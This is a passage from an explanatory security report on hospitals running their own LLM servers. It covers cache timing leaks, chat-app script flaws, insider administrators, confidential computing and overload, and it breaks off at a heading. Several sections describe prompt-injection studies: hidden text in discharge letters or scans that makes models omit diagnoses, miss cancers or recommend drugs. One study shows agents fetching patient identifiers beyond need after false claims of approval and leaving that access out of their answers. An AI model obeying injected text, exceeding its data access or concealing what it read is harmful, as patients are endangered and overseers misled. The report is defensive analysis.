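A hospital's engineers can run the same check on their own server by requesting the model list from a ward workstation and from outside the building, then comparing any list they get with the models they installed. An unfamiliar name is a reason to investigate, but a list that matches proves little because an intruder can delete entries.

They should also look for model names that end in "cloud", which appeared on 79% of the servers Rapid7 found. These models run on Ollama's machines, even though they are listed beside the local ones. If the hospital's server is signed in to an Ollama account, a staff member who picks one could send a patient's report to an outside company without realising. Ollama has a setting that turns these models off.

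### Leaks between users of one server

Users of a shared server can sometimes learn about each other without breaking in. Many servers use prefix caching, which reuses the KV cache from an earlier request when a new prompt begins with the same text. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, report that 86.4% of prompt tokens on one company's vLLM server came from the cache. The share is probably lower in a hospital, because those prompts came from a coding agent, which repeatedly sends the same long instructions. But requests to a chat service also usually begin with the same system prompt, and few operators would want to give up the saved computation.

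A reply that uses the cache starts sooner, and a user can measure the difference. Suppose a department's template begins each prompt with the patient's name and date of birth. A curious employee could send the same opening with a neighbour's details and time the reply. An unusually fast start would suggest that someone had recently asked about that person. The employee has to guess the text exactly from the first word, and other traffic makes the timing less reliable. The attack is therefore better suited to confirming a suspicion, such as whether a local politician is a patient, than to stealing a whole report. Putting the patient's details later in the prompt, after text that varies, makes the guess harder.

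vLLM can separate groups of users, often called tenants, with a cache salt. This is a value that the application attaches to each request. The server includes it when it computes the label for the cached results, so only requests with the same salt can reuse them. A salt for each department would still let colleagues probe one another, while a salt for each user would prevent that but make the server process the common system prompt again for everyone. The chat application or proxy has to set the value, because a user who could choose it might copy someone else's. A malformed salt could also crash some vLLM servers before version 0.30.0.

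Cached images must also be kept separate, but LMCache shortened each image's fingerprint to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. Among 300 cached images, the chance that at least two share a value is about 50%. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) warns that such a collision can corrupt cached entries, and classes it as a local attack that is difficult to carry out. But in a hospital that sends every scan with the same instructions, two patients' images might collide by accident, and the model could then describe one patient's scan using results from the other's. This risk is inferred from the arithmetic, not from a reported case. The flaw affected versions up to 0.4.6, and in July 2026 the fix was still awaiting approval.

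Salts also don't protect against an attacker who reads the memory directly, as Bleeding Llama allowed, because one process holds every user's text. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user alleged that anyone who could connect to LMCache could read other tenants' cached data without logging in. This was one of six reports from the same account, and the maintainers had not confirmed them when The Hacker News covered them.

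Running a separate server process for each tenant gives stronger protection. A hospital could run one for clinical staff and another for research and administration, so that a memory leak in one would not expose the other's prompts. This takes more GPU memory, since each process normally loads its own copy of the weights. Two copies of a model compressed to 35 GB take up 70 GB of the 80 GB on a typical H100, before either process has stored any cache. An attacker who gains root on a machine running both processes can still read the prompts in both, so the most sensitive work needs its own machine.

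## What can an attacker do from a clinician's computer or a hostile document?

An attacker who controls a clinician's computer can use the model through that clinician's account. They can read the clinician's old chats and, if the model has access to the record system, ask it to search for patients. An attacker who can't reach any computer in the hospital can send it a document that contains instructions for the model, then wait for a staff member to ask for a summary. Neither attack needs a flaw in the inference server, because the request comes from a real account with permission to make it.

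### Stolen and unattended sessions

When a radiologist logs in, the chat application gives her browser a session token, a string of characters that the browser sends with every later request so she doesn't have to re-enter her password. An infostealer such as the one behind the fake Privacy Filter can copy the token, and the attacker can then act as her until it expires. If the proxy accepts connections only from inside the hospital, the attacker can send requests through the radiologist's workstation, and the server's log will show her account and computer.

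An attacker on a ward may not need malware. In Help Net Security's *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven explains that hospitals relax some controls because any delay may affect a patient, and that ward workstations stay logged in for the whole shift. Anyone who sits down at one can open the chat application as the logged-in user.

The chat history makes a session more valuable to an attacker. Nowak and colleagues report that Bonn's data protection officer required the service to keep chats for no more than 30 days. A radiologist who simplifies ten reports each working day would still have about 200 reports in her history. Without a limit, an attacker could read everything she had ever pasted in and not deleted. An attacker could also use her workstation to start a ransomware attack.

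### Scripts in the chat window

An attacker can also steal a session through the chat application. In cross-site scripting, the application displays one user's content so that another user's browser runs it as code. The browser treats this script as part of the trusted page, so the script can read whatever the page can read. Open WebUI, the chat application in the Bonn system, has had several cross-site scripting flaws.

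In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks found a flaw in Direct Connections, a feature that links Open WebUI to outside model servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Severity Flaw in Open WebUI Affects AI Connections*, the attacker had to persuade someone to connect to a malicious server posing as a legitimate one. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64496* (2025) reports that the feature is off by default and that version 0.6.35 fixed the flaw.

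The flaws published in 2026 are a greater concern for an isolated hospital, because the attacker can store the script in the hospital's own system. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26193* describes one that an attacker could spread through a link to a shared chat. In another, the script was in a model's profile picture. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54013* (2026), Open WebUI's developers had already blocked such scripts in users' pictures but forgot the models' pictures, and the permission needed to add a model's picture is on by default. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70492* (2026) describes a script in a chat message that ran when the application failed to display a mathematical formula. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70486* (2026) covers a similar problem in file previews.

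Most of these attacks require an account on the system, so an attacker would mainly use them to move from a stolen account to a more powerful one. Wiz's *CVE-2026-56398*, on a related flaw, reports that the attacker gains the victim's chat history and any stored API keys, and may be able to run commands on the server if the victim is allowed to install tools.

Updating fixes the known flaws, and a hospital can reduce its exposure to future flaws by switching off chat sharing and custom models for staff who don't need them. Open WebUI kept the token in browser storage that scripts on the page can read. Web applications can instead keep it in a cookie that scripts can't read. This would stop a script from copying the token, but the script could still send requests as the victim while the page was open.

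### When the model can search the records

A hospital that connects its model to the record system usually makes it an agent, which is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, known as tools. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn a doctor's request into database queries, for example to find every patient with a certain diagnosis and set of laboratory results.

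An agent that can query patient records greatly increases what an attacker can collect in one session. Someone browsing by hand must open records one at a time. At a minute each, 1,000 records would take almost 17 hours, and a radiologist who opened that many would stand out in the access log. With an agent, the attacker could type one sentence to request a list of all patients with HIV, without learning how the record system works. If the agent queries the database through its own account, the log may not show which clinician's session the request came from.

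A hospital might try to prevent this with standing instructions that tell the agent to retrieve only what a task requires. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested such instructions in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patient records. Some tasks needed only clinical information, but the agent also had a tool that returned direct identifiers. The researchers varied the strictness of the instructions and the wording of the user's request.

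Two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120b, were open-weight. With instructions in place, these two and the proprietary Qwen3.6-Plus fetched unnecessary identifiers in at most 1.3% of plain requests, but in 43% to 76% of requests where the user claimed that the access had been approved. Under the strictest instructions, when a model fetched the identifiers, it left them out of its final answer roughly half to nine-tenths of the time, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed those cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched unnecessary identifiers, and GPT-5.5 did so only under the two weakest settings, but hospitals cannot download either model.

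The study measured unnecessary access, not theft. It still shows that instructions to the model are weak access control, since anyone with a stolen session can falsely claim that a supervisor has approved the request.

### Models on laptops and phones

When a model runs on a central server, an attacker who steals one session sees one user's chats, but a break-in at the server could expose everyone's. Running the model on each laptop or phone instead removes the shared store, but an attacker who controls a device has its chats, the model and the software that runs it. They could replace the weights or edit the chat template, and no central log would record the change. The hospital also has to secure and update every device separately, and a tampered update to a program such as Ollama could compromise a laptop without any mistake by its user.

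*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that helps diagnose conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The app runs three small open-weight models on the phone, combines their answers, and never sends patient data to a server. The paper cites evidence that soldiers are less likely to seek treatment if they think their commanders might see the data. Keeping the conversation on the phone may decide whether those patients use the app at all.

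The zero-egress guarantee covers transmission to servers, so it doesn't help if someone steals an unlocked phone or installs spyware on it. Preuveneers, who worked on a diabetes app in 2008, told Help Net Security that the first assumption he would now drop is that the phone is a trusted personal device, because it runs dozens of other companies' apps. Encryption protects a laptop or phone that is switched off when stolen, but malware on a device in use can read what the user reads.

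### How a document gives the model orders

Goh and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, where the user types instructions that override the developer's, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in material the model reads, such as a web page or an imported clinical note. Indirect injection is possible because an LLM receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The software can label one part as the doctor's request and another as a letter, but nothing forces the model to treat the letter only as information.

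Suppose an attacker sends a referral letter as a PDF with an extra paragraph in white text on a white background. A clerk files the letter in the patient's record. When a doctor asks for a summary, the software extracts all the file's text, including the white paragraph, and adds it to the prompt. If the paragraph contains an instruction to leave out chronic conditions, the summary may omit the patient's kidney disease. If the model is an agent, the attacker could use the paragraph to instruct it to look up other patients or change a medication list, and the software would carry out the request with whatever access the agent has.

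Besides using white text, an attacker can hide instructions with altered fonts, which make the letters on the page differ from the characters that software extracts, or in hidden comments in web pages. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes related work on both methods and on PhantomLint, a detector that looks for differences between what a person sees and what a model receives. A hospital could get a similar effect by turning each page into an image and reading the text from that, although very faint text might still get through.

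*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary attack on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model that a hospital could run. The researchers added a fake style guide to the middle of each of 50 real discharge letters, instructing the model to write one short, optimistic paragraph and never to list diagnoses, abnormal results or medications. They then gave only the answers to another model, which flagged 2 of the 50 as manipulated. Two doctors who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none. The doctors didn't have the original letters, so a clinician who knew the patient might still notice the manipulation, but the results show that nobody can rely on the summary alone to reveal that something is missing.

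In a second test, the hidden text told the model to recommend two drugs, including nifedipine, to patients with high blood pressure. When the researchers disguised the instruction as a system command, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases, compared with none for the unaltered letters. Nifedipine is an ordinary treatment for high blood pressure, so the answers looked normal.

### Images, videos and persuasive notes

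Attackers can put the same kind of instruction in a picture. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, adding text that told the model to say the organ looked healthy. Some of the text was tiny or nearly the same colour as its background. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers in the original images and 89% under attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the fewest cancers under attack, but its miss rate still rose from 17% to 57%. Asking a second copy of the model to check for malicious content didn't solve the problem.

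Those models date from 2024, and none was open-weight. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) included an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-VL, and tested models on 100 clips from operations and endoscopies. Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 16% when false text appeared throughout the clip, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80% to 50%. In a smaller test, Qwen correctly identified 70% of the clips without bleeding, but only 3% when the text claimed that there was bleeding.

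Malware on the clinician's computer could also add instructions to the clinician's messages. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) inserted instructions into the user's messages in 108 simulated consultations with three small commercial models, and got unsafe advice in 102. They then simulated malicious code in the browser that altered the first message before sending it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. A hostile letter would probably succeed less often, because the instructions in these tests seemed to come from the user, whom models are trained to obey.

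Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, put the attack in the patient's record instead. They took 591 exam-style medical cases and added to each a passage that argued for a wrong answer. The passage changed the answer to the attacker's choice in 29% of the cases that Qwen3.8-27B had previously answered correctly, and in 52% of those that Llama-3.3-70B had. Having a team of agents discuss the case did not reliably prevent this, because every agent read the same passage. One team of Llama agents did worse than the single model, at 61%.

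The most troublesome passages contained no instructions. A note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists worked on the agent teams in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the best existing defence against that attack. The note reads like something a colleague might write, so a filter that looks for commands misses it.

When Sakib and colleagues asked the same models separately whether the patient's findings supported the added passage, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had followed it. The researchers built a defence on this result. It separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations, and removes any judgement that the findings don't support. The defence lowered the attack's success rate to between 4% and 7%. An invented laboratory value would probably be harder to catch,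 since the defence uses findings as evidence.

### Is an internal database trusted data?

Nowak and colleagues suggest that the Bonn system could later run agents. They are right that an agent that reads only internal clinical databases would avoid hostile web pages, and that default-deny egress would block an attempt to send records out of the hospital. They also argue that such an agent processes trusted data, which lowers the risk of prompt injection from outside. But a hospital's databases are full of text and images from elsewhere, so not all of the data can be trusted.

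Clusmann and colleagues point out that outside radiologists send scans on CDs or through servers with varying protection. Sakib and colleagues note that progress notes often contain text copied from other systems. Referral letters and messages from patients also end up in the record. Storing this material in an internal database doesn't make it safer. A summary altered by an attack can harm a patient even if no data leaves the building. If a doctor saves the summary, it becomes an internal note under the doctor's name, and the model may read it again at the next visit.

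None of these experiments shows how often hostile text gets into real records, and Sakib and colleagues explicitly left that question out. An attacker who wants to harm a particular patient would also need to get a plausible document into the right file. The risk may therefore be low today, but the hospital can't dismiss it just because the database is internal. A more practical approach is to record where each document came from and restrict what an agent may do after reading one from outside.

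### What limiting the agent achieves

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured the effect of such restrictions in an application that writes medical reports. In the original version, one agent had every tool and received all the data. The redesign divided the work among several agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and blocked all other tool calls. Kearns put hostile instructions into patients' free-text fields and into the notes attached to a collection of reference X-rays, and ran 40 scenarios on five commercial models.

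| Attacker's goal | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 diagnosis | 59% | 40% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 13% | 4% |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40% | 0% |

In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still tried to make the forbidden call, but the software blocked it. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the diagnosis. When the instruction was in a free-text field, the redesign reduced the success rate of attacks on the diagnosis only from 77% to 73%. An agent that writes a report has to be able to state a diagnosis, so no restriction on its tools can prevent it from stating the wrong one.

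Kearns tested a single application with synthetic patients and ran each scenario only once per model. Still, the result is what one would expect from the design. A hospital can use tool limits to protect other patients' records, but it needs a separate check on what the model writes about the patient in question.

### Controls that clinicians can live with

Short sessions reduce how long an attacker can use a stolen token or an unattended workstation, but they also take time from patient care. If logging back in takes 15 seconds, a nurse who does it 40 times in a shift loses ten minutes. Preuveneers warns that people work around controls that get in their way. A reasonable compromise is to keep the record system easy to open and apply the shorter limit to the AI service, since a doctor can usually wait a moment for a summary but may need to see a patient's allergies immediately.

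Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a hardware security key, ties the login to the website's real address, so a fake page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. It takes staff little time once set up, although the hospital needs a quick procedure for lost keys. It doesn't protect a session token that malware copies after login. To reduce that risk, the hospital can tie the session to one device, where the software supports it, and cancel all of a user's sessions when it suspects theft.

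The record system should check access for each patient, using the clinician's own permissions, every time the agent makes a request. An agent that can open only the record on the clinician's screen can't produce a list of everyone with HIV. But it also can't answer legitimate questions about groups of patients, so researchers and quality managers would need a separate service with its own approval.

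Before a tool runs, software can also check whether the task needs the data. Lee, Banerjee and Lee had DeepSeek V4 Pro review its own requests for identifiers, using a written rule about which tasks needed them. It let through 12 of 1,356 unnecessary requests and blocked 48 of 3,832 necessary ones. The results would probably be worse in a hospital, because the researchers used the same rule to decide which requests were necessary. If the type of task is known in advance, a fixed rule can make this check without a model. The researchers also recommend logging every tool call with its purpose, since the final answer often doesn't show what the agent read.

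Requiring a clinician's approval before high-impact actions, as Goh and colleagues recommend, protects patients only if the clinician checks the actions before approving them. An approval screen showing only the model's summary would not have revealed the omissions in Hauke's experiment, so the screen should also show the relevant passages of the original documents and identify which came from outside. The extra reading takes time, which is a good reason to require approval only for actions that could cause harm.

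In emergencies, hospitals use break-glass access, which lets a clinician open a restricted record immediately and leaves the audit until afterwards. The agent should not be able to grant this access, because false claims of approval persuaded models more often than any other wording in the study by Lee, Banerjee and Lee. The clinician should have to request it in the record system, for one patient and a short time. Someone with a stolen session could still make that request, so the hospital should immediately ask the account's owner, on another device, whether they made it.

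## What can administrators and maintenance vendors see and change?

An administrator of the inference server can read every prompt and answer that passes through it, and can change the model, its system prompt and the audit logs. A maintenance vendor with an administrator account can do the same remotely. Neither needs to steal a clinician's session, because running the service requires this access.

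### What an administrator can read

The chat database is the easiest target. An administrator can open it through the chat application, if the software lets administrators view users' chats, or copy the file from the disk. Copying the file bypasses the application, so the application's own log doesn't record it.

Reading prompts that nobody saves takes slightly more work. An administrator can turn on request logging and restart the server, which then writes the text of every new request to a file. An engineer investigating a fault may also take a snapshot of GPU memory, including any conversations in the KV cache. Tahera and colleagues list people whose jobs involve this kind of access: operators who watch dashboards and read runtime logs, platform engineers who debug memory, and teams that store embeddings while tuning performance. They also warn that an insider can link traces from several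 sessions to reconstruct one patient's history of care. Their review classifies what insiders could do but doesn't report how often this has happened.

| Action | How the administrator does it | Trace it normally leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Read saved chats | Copies the database or restores a backup | An entry in the file-access log, if someone has switched that on, or in the backup software's history |
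| Read new prompts | Turns on request logging | A restart, a changed setting and a growing log file |
| Read existing logs and dashboards | Opens them | Often nothing |
| Read cached text | Takes a snapshot of GPU or system memory | A command history and a large file, both of which the administrator can delete |
| Change the system prompt | Edits it in the chat application | Perhaps a new timestamp |
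| Change the weights | Replaces the file and restarts the server | A different hash |
| Change access groups | Adds an account to a group | An event in the log of the staff directory |
| Change the logging | Switches it off or deletes entries | A gap |

Altered weights can make a model give false medical answers, but an administrator can get a similar result by editing the system prompt, without training the model or using special software. One added sentence telling the model to leave out incidental findings could remove incidental lung nodules from every CT report it simplifies. The radiologist never sees the system prompt, and the administrator can restore the original an hour later. A hospital that checks only the hash of the weights would not detect the edit.

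Most of these traces are on machines that the administrator controls, so they are better at revealing carelessness than a deliberate attack.

### Curiosity, malice, mistakes and stolen accounts

A curious employee only wants to find out about a neighbour or colleague. Chat histories make this easy, because searching for a surname may bring up a summary of the person's case. These employees seldom tamper with logs, so regular log review should catch many of them, and knowing about the review will deter others.

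A malicious administrator, who may want to sell data or harm the hospital, plans ways to avoid the controls. Logs on the server are of little use against this person, so the hospital needs a second person or a separate machine to provide a check that the administrator can't influence.

An engineer can also expose patient data by mistake. Suppose an engineer turns on request logging to find out why the server crashed, fixes the fault and forgets to turn logging off. At 2,000 prompts a day, the log holds about 360,000 prompts after six months, and nobody thinks of it as patient data. The engineer might then attach it to a support request. A logging option that switches itself off after a day would prevent this, but threats of discipline don't, because the engineer doesn't realise that anything is wrong.

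An outsider with an administrator's account has the same access as a member of staff but may behave differently, such as by logging in from an unfamiliar device or working unusually fast. Patching does not necessarily keep them out. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of the incidents in which attackers gained higher privileges involved no software flaw. Excessive permissions and stolen credentials were often enough. Phishing-resistant login makes an account harder to steal, but it doesn't stop staff from misusing their own accounts.

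### What the breach figures count

In 2024, US organisations reported 74,299 health care breaches that each affected fewer than 500 people, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. They classed 69,773 of these (94%) as unauthorised access or disclosure. At first sight, these figures suggest that insiders cause nearly all breaches in health care.

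That category describes what happened to the data, not who was responsible or why. It covers employees opening the records of co-workers, relatives and friends, and a clinic sending test results to the wrong patient. The data was mainly on paper in 60% of all the small breaches. Small breaches involving unauthorised access or disclosure affected fewer than three people on average.

Among the 663 larger breaches, organisations classed 534 as hacking and 108 as unauthorised access or disclosure. In the largest of those 108, a business associate mistakenly put the PHI of about 483,000 people on its own website. Organisations can choose only one type of breach per report, so they would probably class a break-in through an administrator's stolen account as hacking.

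Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) counted 1,438 health-care breaches with confirmed disclosure of data and found internal actors in 19% of them, or about 270. The data covered November 2024 to October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The internal share includes accidents. The most common errors in health care were sending data to the wrong recipient, losing devices and misconfiguring systems. Verizon notes in its chapter on finance that breaches by insiders are mainly accidental. Across all industries, it attributed 3% of breaches to privilege misuse, the deliberate misuse of legitimate access, compared with 7% and 8% in the two previous editions.

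Both sets of figures leave out insiders who were never caught. The HHS Office for Civil Rights found organisations that never reviewed their activity logs, or reviewed them only after an incident. The published totals don't separate administrators from other staff, or AI servers from other systems. The evidence supports planning for mistakes first. A malicious administrator is probably much rarer, but could take the whole chat database, whereas a curious nurse might open a few records.

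### Tools that control many machines at once

Hospitals have too many computers for engineers to visit each one, so they use tools that manage many computers from one place. Someone who controls such a tool may be able to take over the inference server without attacking it directly.

The directory service stores staff accounts and their groups, and the chat application usually relies on it to control who may log in. An attacker who controls the directory can reset a radiologist's password or add an account to the administrator group.

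Hospitals use device-management consoles mainly for laptops and phones, to install software, run scripts and erase lost devices. If a console also manages the inference server, everyone who can run scripts from it is in effect an administrator of that server, even if they aren't on any access list.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a separate computer on the motherboard, often with its own network port. Engineers use it to view the server's screen, restart the server or start it from a different disk image, even when the operating system isn't running. An attacker with access to the controller could start the server from their own image and read any disk that the hospital hasn't encrypted. The server's normal log would show only that it had been off for a while. The hospital should put these controllers on a network that ward workstations can't reach, and replace any default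 passwords.

Remote maintenance links extend this power to another company. A vendor that supports 50 hospitals may have 50 such links, so an attacker who breaks into the vendor could try them all. Business associates reported 106 of the 663 large breaches in 2024, but those breaches affected about 207 million people, 85% of the total. A single ransomware attack accounted for about 192 million of them, which shows how much harm one supplier's failure can do but makes the 85% figure a poor guide to a typical vendor.

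### How attackers wiped Stryker's devices

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased thousands of devices at Stryker, a US medical technology company. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that day, citing an anonymous source, that the attackers had used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for managing devices, to send a wipe command to every connected device. An employee told the Irish Examiner that personal phones with Outlook installed lost their data too.

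A week later, CISA (2026) published an alert about the attack, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker, urging organisations to secure Intune and similar software against misuse. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* also reports that the attackers used Intune's own wipe function.

How the attackers got into Intune is less certain. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays a claim from another outlet's source that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's cloud directory. SOCRadar repeats a figure of nearly 80,000 devices wiped in three hours, but cautions that Stryker has not confirmed the full sequence of events. The attackers claimed more than 200,000, a number The Record also gives, while Cybersecurity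 Dive refers only to thousands.

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) disclosed on 23 March that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, although early reports had described an attack without malware and Stryker had at first ruled malware out. The file could not spread by itself. The Justice Department, which links the group that claimed the attack to Iran's intelligence ministry, calls it a "destructive malware attack". But the wipe command itself was a normal feature of the console, so antivirus software would have had little reason to block it.

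Stryker also sells communication systems that run on hospitals' own servers, some with VPN connections back to the company. Stryker told customers that the attack had not affected these systems because they work without the company's network. It also said that it maintains several of its communication products over connections separate from the affected network. Outside investigators working with the company found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' systems.

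Some hospitals disconnected from Stryker anyway. According to The Record, prosecutors said the disruption interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where clinicians had to rely on radio consultations and verbal descriptions. Stryker said that LIFENET, its system for transmitting data from emergency heart monitors, was working normally, but that some hospitals might have paused transmissions. If both accounts concern the same service, the hospitals' precaution caused at least part of the harm. Stryker announced its full recovery on 10 April, a month after the attack (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*).

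The attack did not involve an inference server, but a hospital that runs one could face the same problems. Its management console might be able to wipe the server along with the ward workstations. The hospital might also have to cut off the supplier of its AI appliance at short notice, without knowing whether the appliance will work on its own. Engineers can test this in advance by disconnecting the maintenance link for a day.

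### Dividing the administrator's power

CISA's first recommendation after the Stryker attack was to give each administrative role only the permissions it needs and to limit which users and devices the role can affect. The team that looks after ward laptops, for example, should not be able to run scripts on the inference server. Administrators should also have an ordinary account for email and a separate one for administration, so that opening a phishing message doesn't give an attacker control of the administrative account.

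The person who runs the server should not also control its audit log. This is difficult in a small hospital with two engineers, but someone who isn't an engineer, such as a privacy officer, could hold the log's administrator password.

CISA recommends that a second administrator approve device wipes, scripts and changes to roles. A hospital can apply the same rule to changes to the model. An engineer proposes a new version, another person examines the change, and a deployment program installs only what both have approved. For a system prompt, the second person should be a clinician, who is more likely to notice that an instruction to keep answers short might make the model leave out a drug warning. Nobody can judge a change to the weights by reading it, so the approver has to check that the file's hash matches the version the hospital tested.

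Approval systems count accounts, but one attacker may control two. If the reports about Stryker are right, the attackers could create an administrator account, and they might have been able to create an approver account the same way. The hospital therefore has to require approval for new administrator accounts in the directory and for changes to the approval rule itself. An administrator with root access to the server could also bypass the deployment program and edit the files directly. A separate machine can detect this by comparing file hashes every hour, unless the administrator has altered the server to return the expected hashes.

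### Keeping logs without keeping patient text

An administrator can't erase a log entry that has already left the server. The server should send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. A malicious administrator could stop the server from sending entries, so the log machine should raise an alarm when they stop arriving.

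It is harder to decide what to log. Dhiman wants hospitals to be able to reconstruct who saw which PHI through the AI system, including prompts and retrieved passages, but also advises them to disable or redact prompt logs. A log of every prompt would be a second chat database. One compromise is to record the time, the account, the patient's number and the documents retrieved, but not their text. This log is still PHI, but a thief would learn much less from it, and investigators could look up the documents in the record system.

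Someone also has to read the log. The hospital can make this easier by planting a chat about an invented patient and setting an alert that triggers when anyone opens it, since no staff member would have a reason to.

Deleting chats soon after they take place limits the damage from curiosity, malice, mistakes and stolen accounts, but only if every copy is deleted. Bonn deletes chats after 30 days. A hospital that did the same but kept its backups for 90 days could still have the text 120 days after the conversation. Tahera and colleagues recommend that caches expire automatically and that diagnostic logs be de-identified and record as little as possible. The audit log has to be kept longer than the chats, which is another reason to leave patient text out of it.

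### Letting the vendor in

A hospital should open a vendor's maintenance link only for a named engineer and a particular job, and the link should close automatically afterwards. A link open for four hours a month is available to an attacker about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who has already broken into the vendor's systems can wait for those four hours, so a hospital engineer should watch or record the session.

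The vendor's account also needs limits, since most maintenance requires no patient text. An engineer can often reproduce a fault with an invented CT report. Where possible, the account should not be able to open the chat database or turn on request logging. Hospital staff should check any log files the vendor requests for patient text before sending them.

### Hiding prompts from the administrator

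Even with all these controls, prompts remain readable in the server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the software in a protected area of memory, often called an enclave.

1. The processor loads the inference software into the enclave and encrypts that memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The operating system outside can move the encrypted data around but can't read it.
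2. While loading the software, the processor computes a hash of it, known as a measurement.
3. A separate key server sends the machine a random number. The processor replies with a report that contains this number, the measurement and a public key created in the enclave. It signs the report with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
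4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions. This check is called remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the model's files. The user's software makes the same check before it sends a prompt, which it encrypts so that only the enclave can read it.

The model runs mainly on the GPU, so the GPU needs similar protection. NVIDIA has offered this since the H100, which Magdeburg uses.

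An administrator who takes a snapshot of the enclave's memory gets only encrypted data. But the encrypted connection has to end inside the enclave, as Dhiman specifies, because if the hospital's reverse proxy decrypts each request first, whoever administers the proxy can read it. The chat database is also exposed unless the application encrypts it with a key that only an enclave can obtain.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software protects patients. An approved version that writes prompts to an ordinary log still passes. An administrator who controls both the inference server and the key server can also add an altered version to the approved list, so the hospital should put someone else in charge of the key server. Kakkad and colleagues count attestation itself, side channels (indirect clues such as timing) and trust in the hardware platform among the remaining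 risks.

### When the attacker can open the server

Confidential computing protects less against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and its socket. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and those for TEE.fail, which works on newer DDR5 memory, cost under $1,000.

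WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. When the processor writes the same data to the same address, it produces the same encrypted result, so a device that records the traffic can recognise repeated values. The researchers used these patterns to recover the secret key that signs attestation reports. With that key, an attacker can sign a report for an unprotected machine, and the key server would accept it in step 4. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to stop.

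This weakness matters more in a hospital than in a large cloud data centre, where the people who can log in to a server often cannot enter the room. In a hospital, one engineer may have both the root password and the key to the server room, and confidential computing is supposed to exclude such an engineer.

Confidential computing is still useful against an outsider with a stolen administrator's account, who can't install an interposer over the network. An insider would have to shut the server down and open the case to install one. A hospital can make this harder to hide by using a camera and a tamper-evident seal, and by investigating every unexplained restart. It should also give the room key and the root password to different people, which costs very little, before paying for confidential computing.

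## What happens when the service is overloaded or held to ransom?

When an on-premises AI service is overloaded, staff wait for answers or get none, and the hospital has only its own GPUs to clear the backlog. Ransomware can make the service unavailable for days or weeks, usually along with the patient records it reads.

### Why a few requests can fill a server

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, and the GPU works through the model's weights again for each token. At 0.04 seconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds and a 32,000-token answer takes about 21 minutes. A one-line prompt can produce either answer, so an attacker can keep the GPU busy with almost no effort.

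A server can generate many answers at once, but each one needs space in the KV cache, and that space grows with every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cache normally takes about 0.33 MB per token. If the hospital compresses the weights to 35 GB and runs them on an 80 GB GPU, at most 45 GB remains for the cache. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer needs about 0.5 GB, so roughly 90 of them fit at once. A request that reaches 32,000 tokens needs over 10 GB, so four of them fill the server and other requests have to wait.

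Smaller machines can handle fewer requests at once, so they overload sooner. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.06* tells users to limit some of its Nemotron models to four simultaneous requests on the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. If each request takes 20 seconds, the machine can answer 12 a minute. If 14 arrive every minute, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait ten minutes to be answered.

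The service can become overloaded without an attacker. If researchers can use the API directly, as the Magdeburg team planned, a single researcher who submits 2,000 letters at once will occupy all four places for nearly three hours.

### Requests that crash the server

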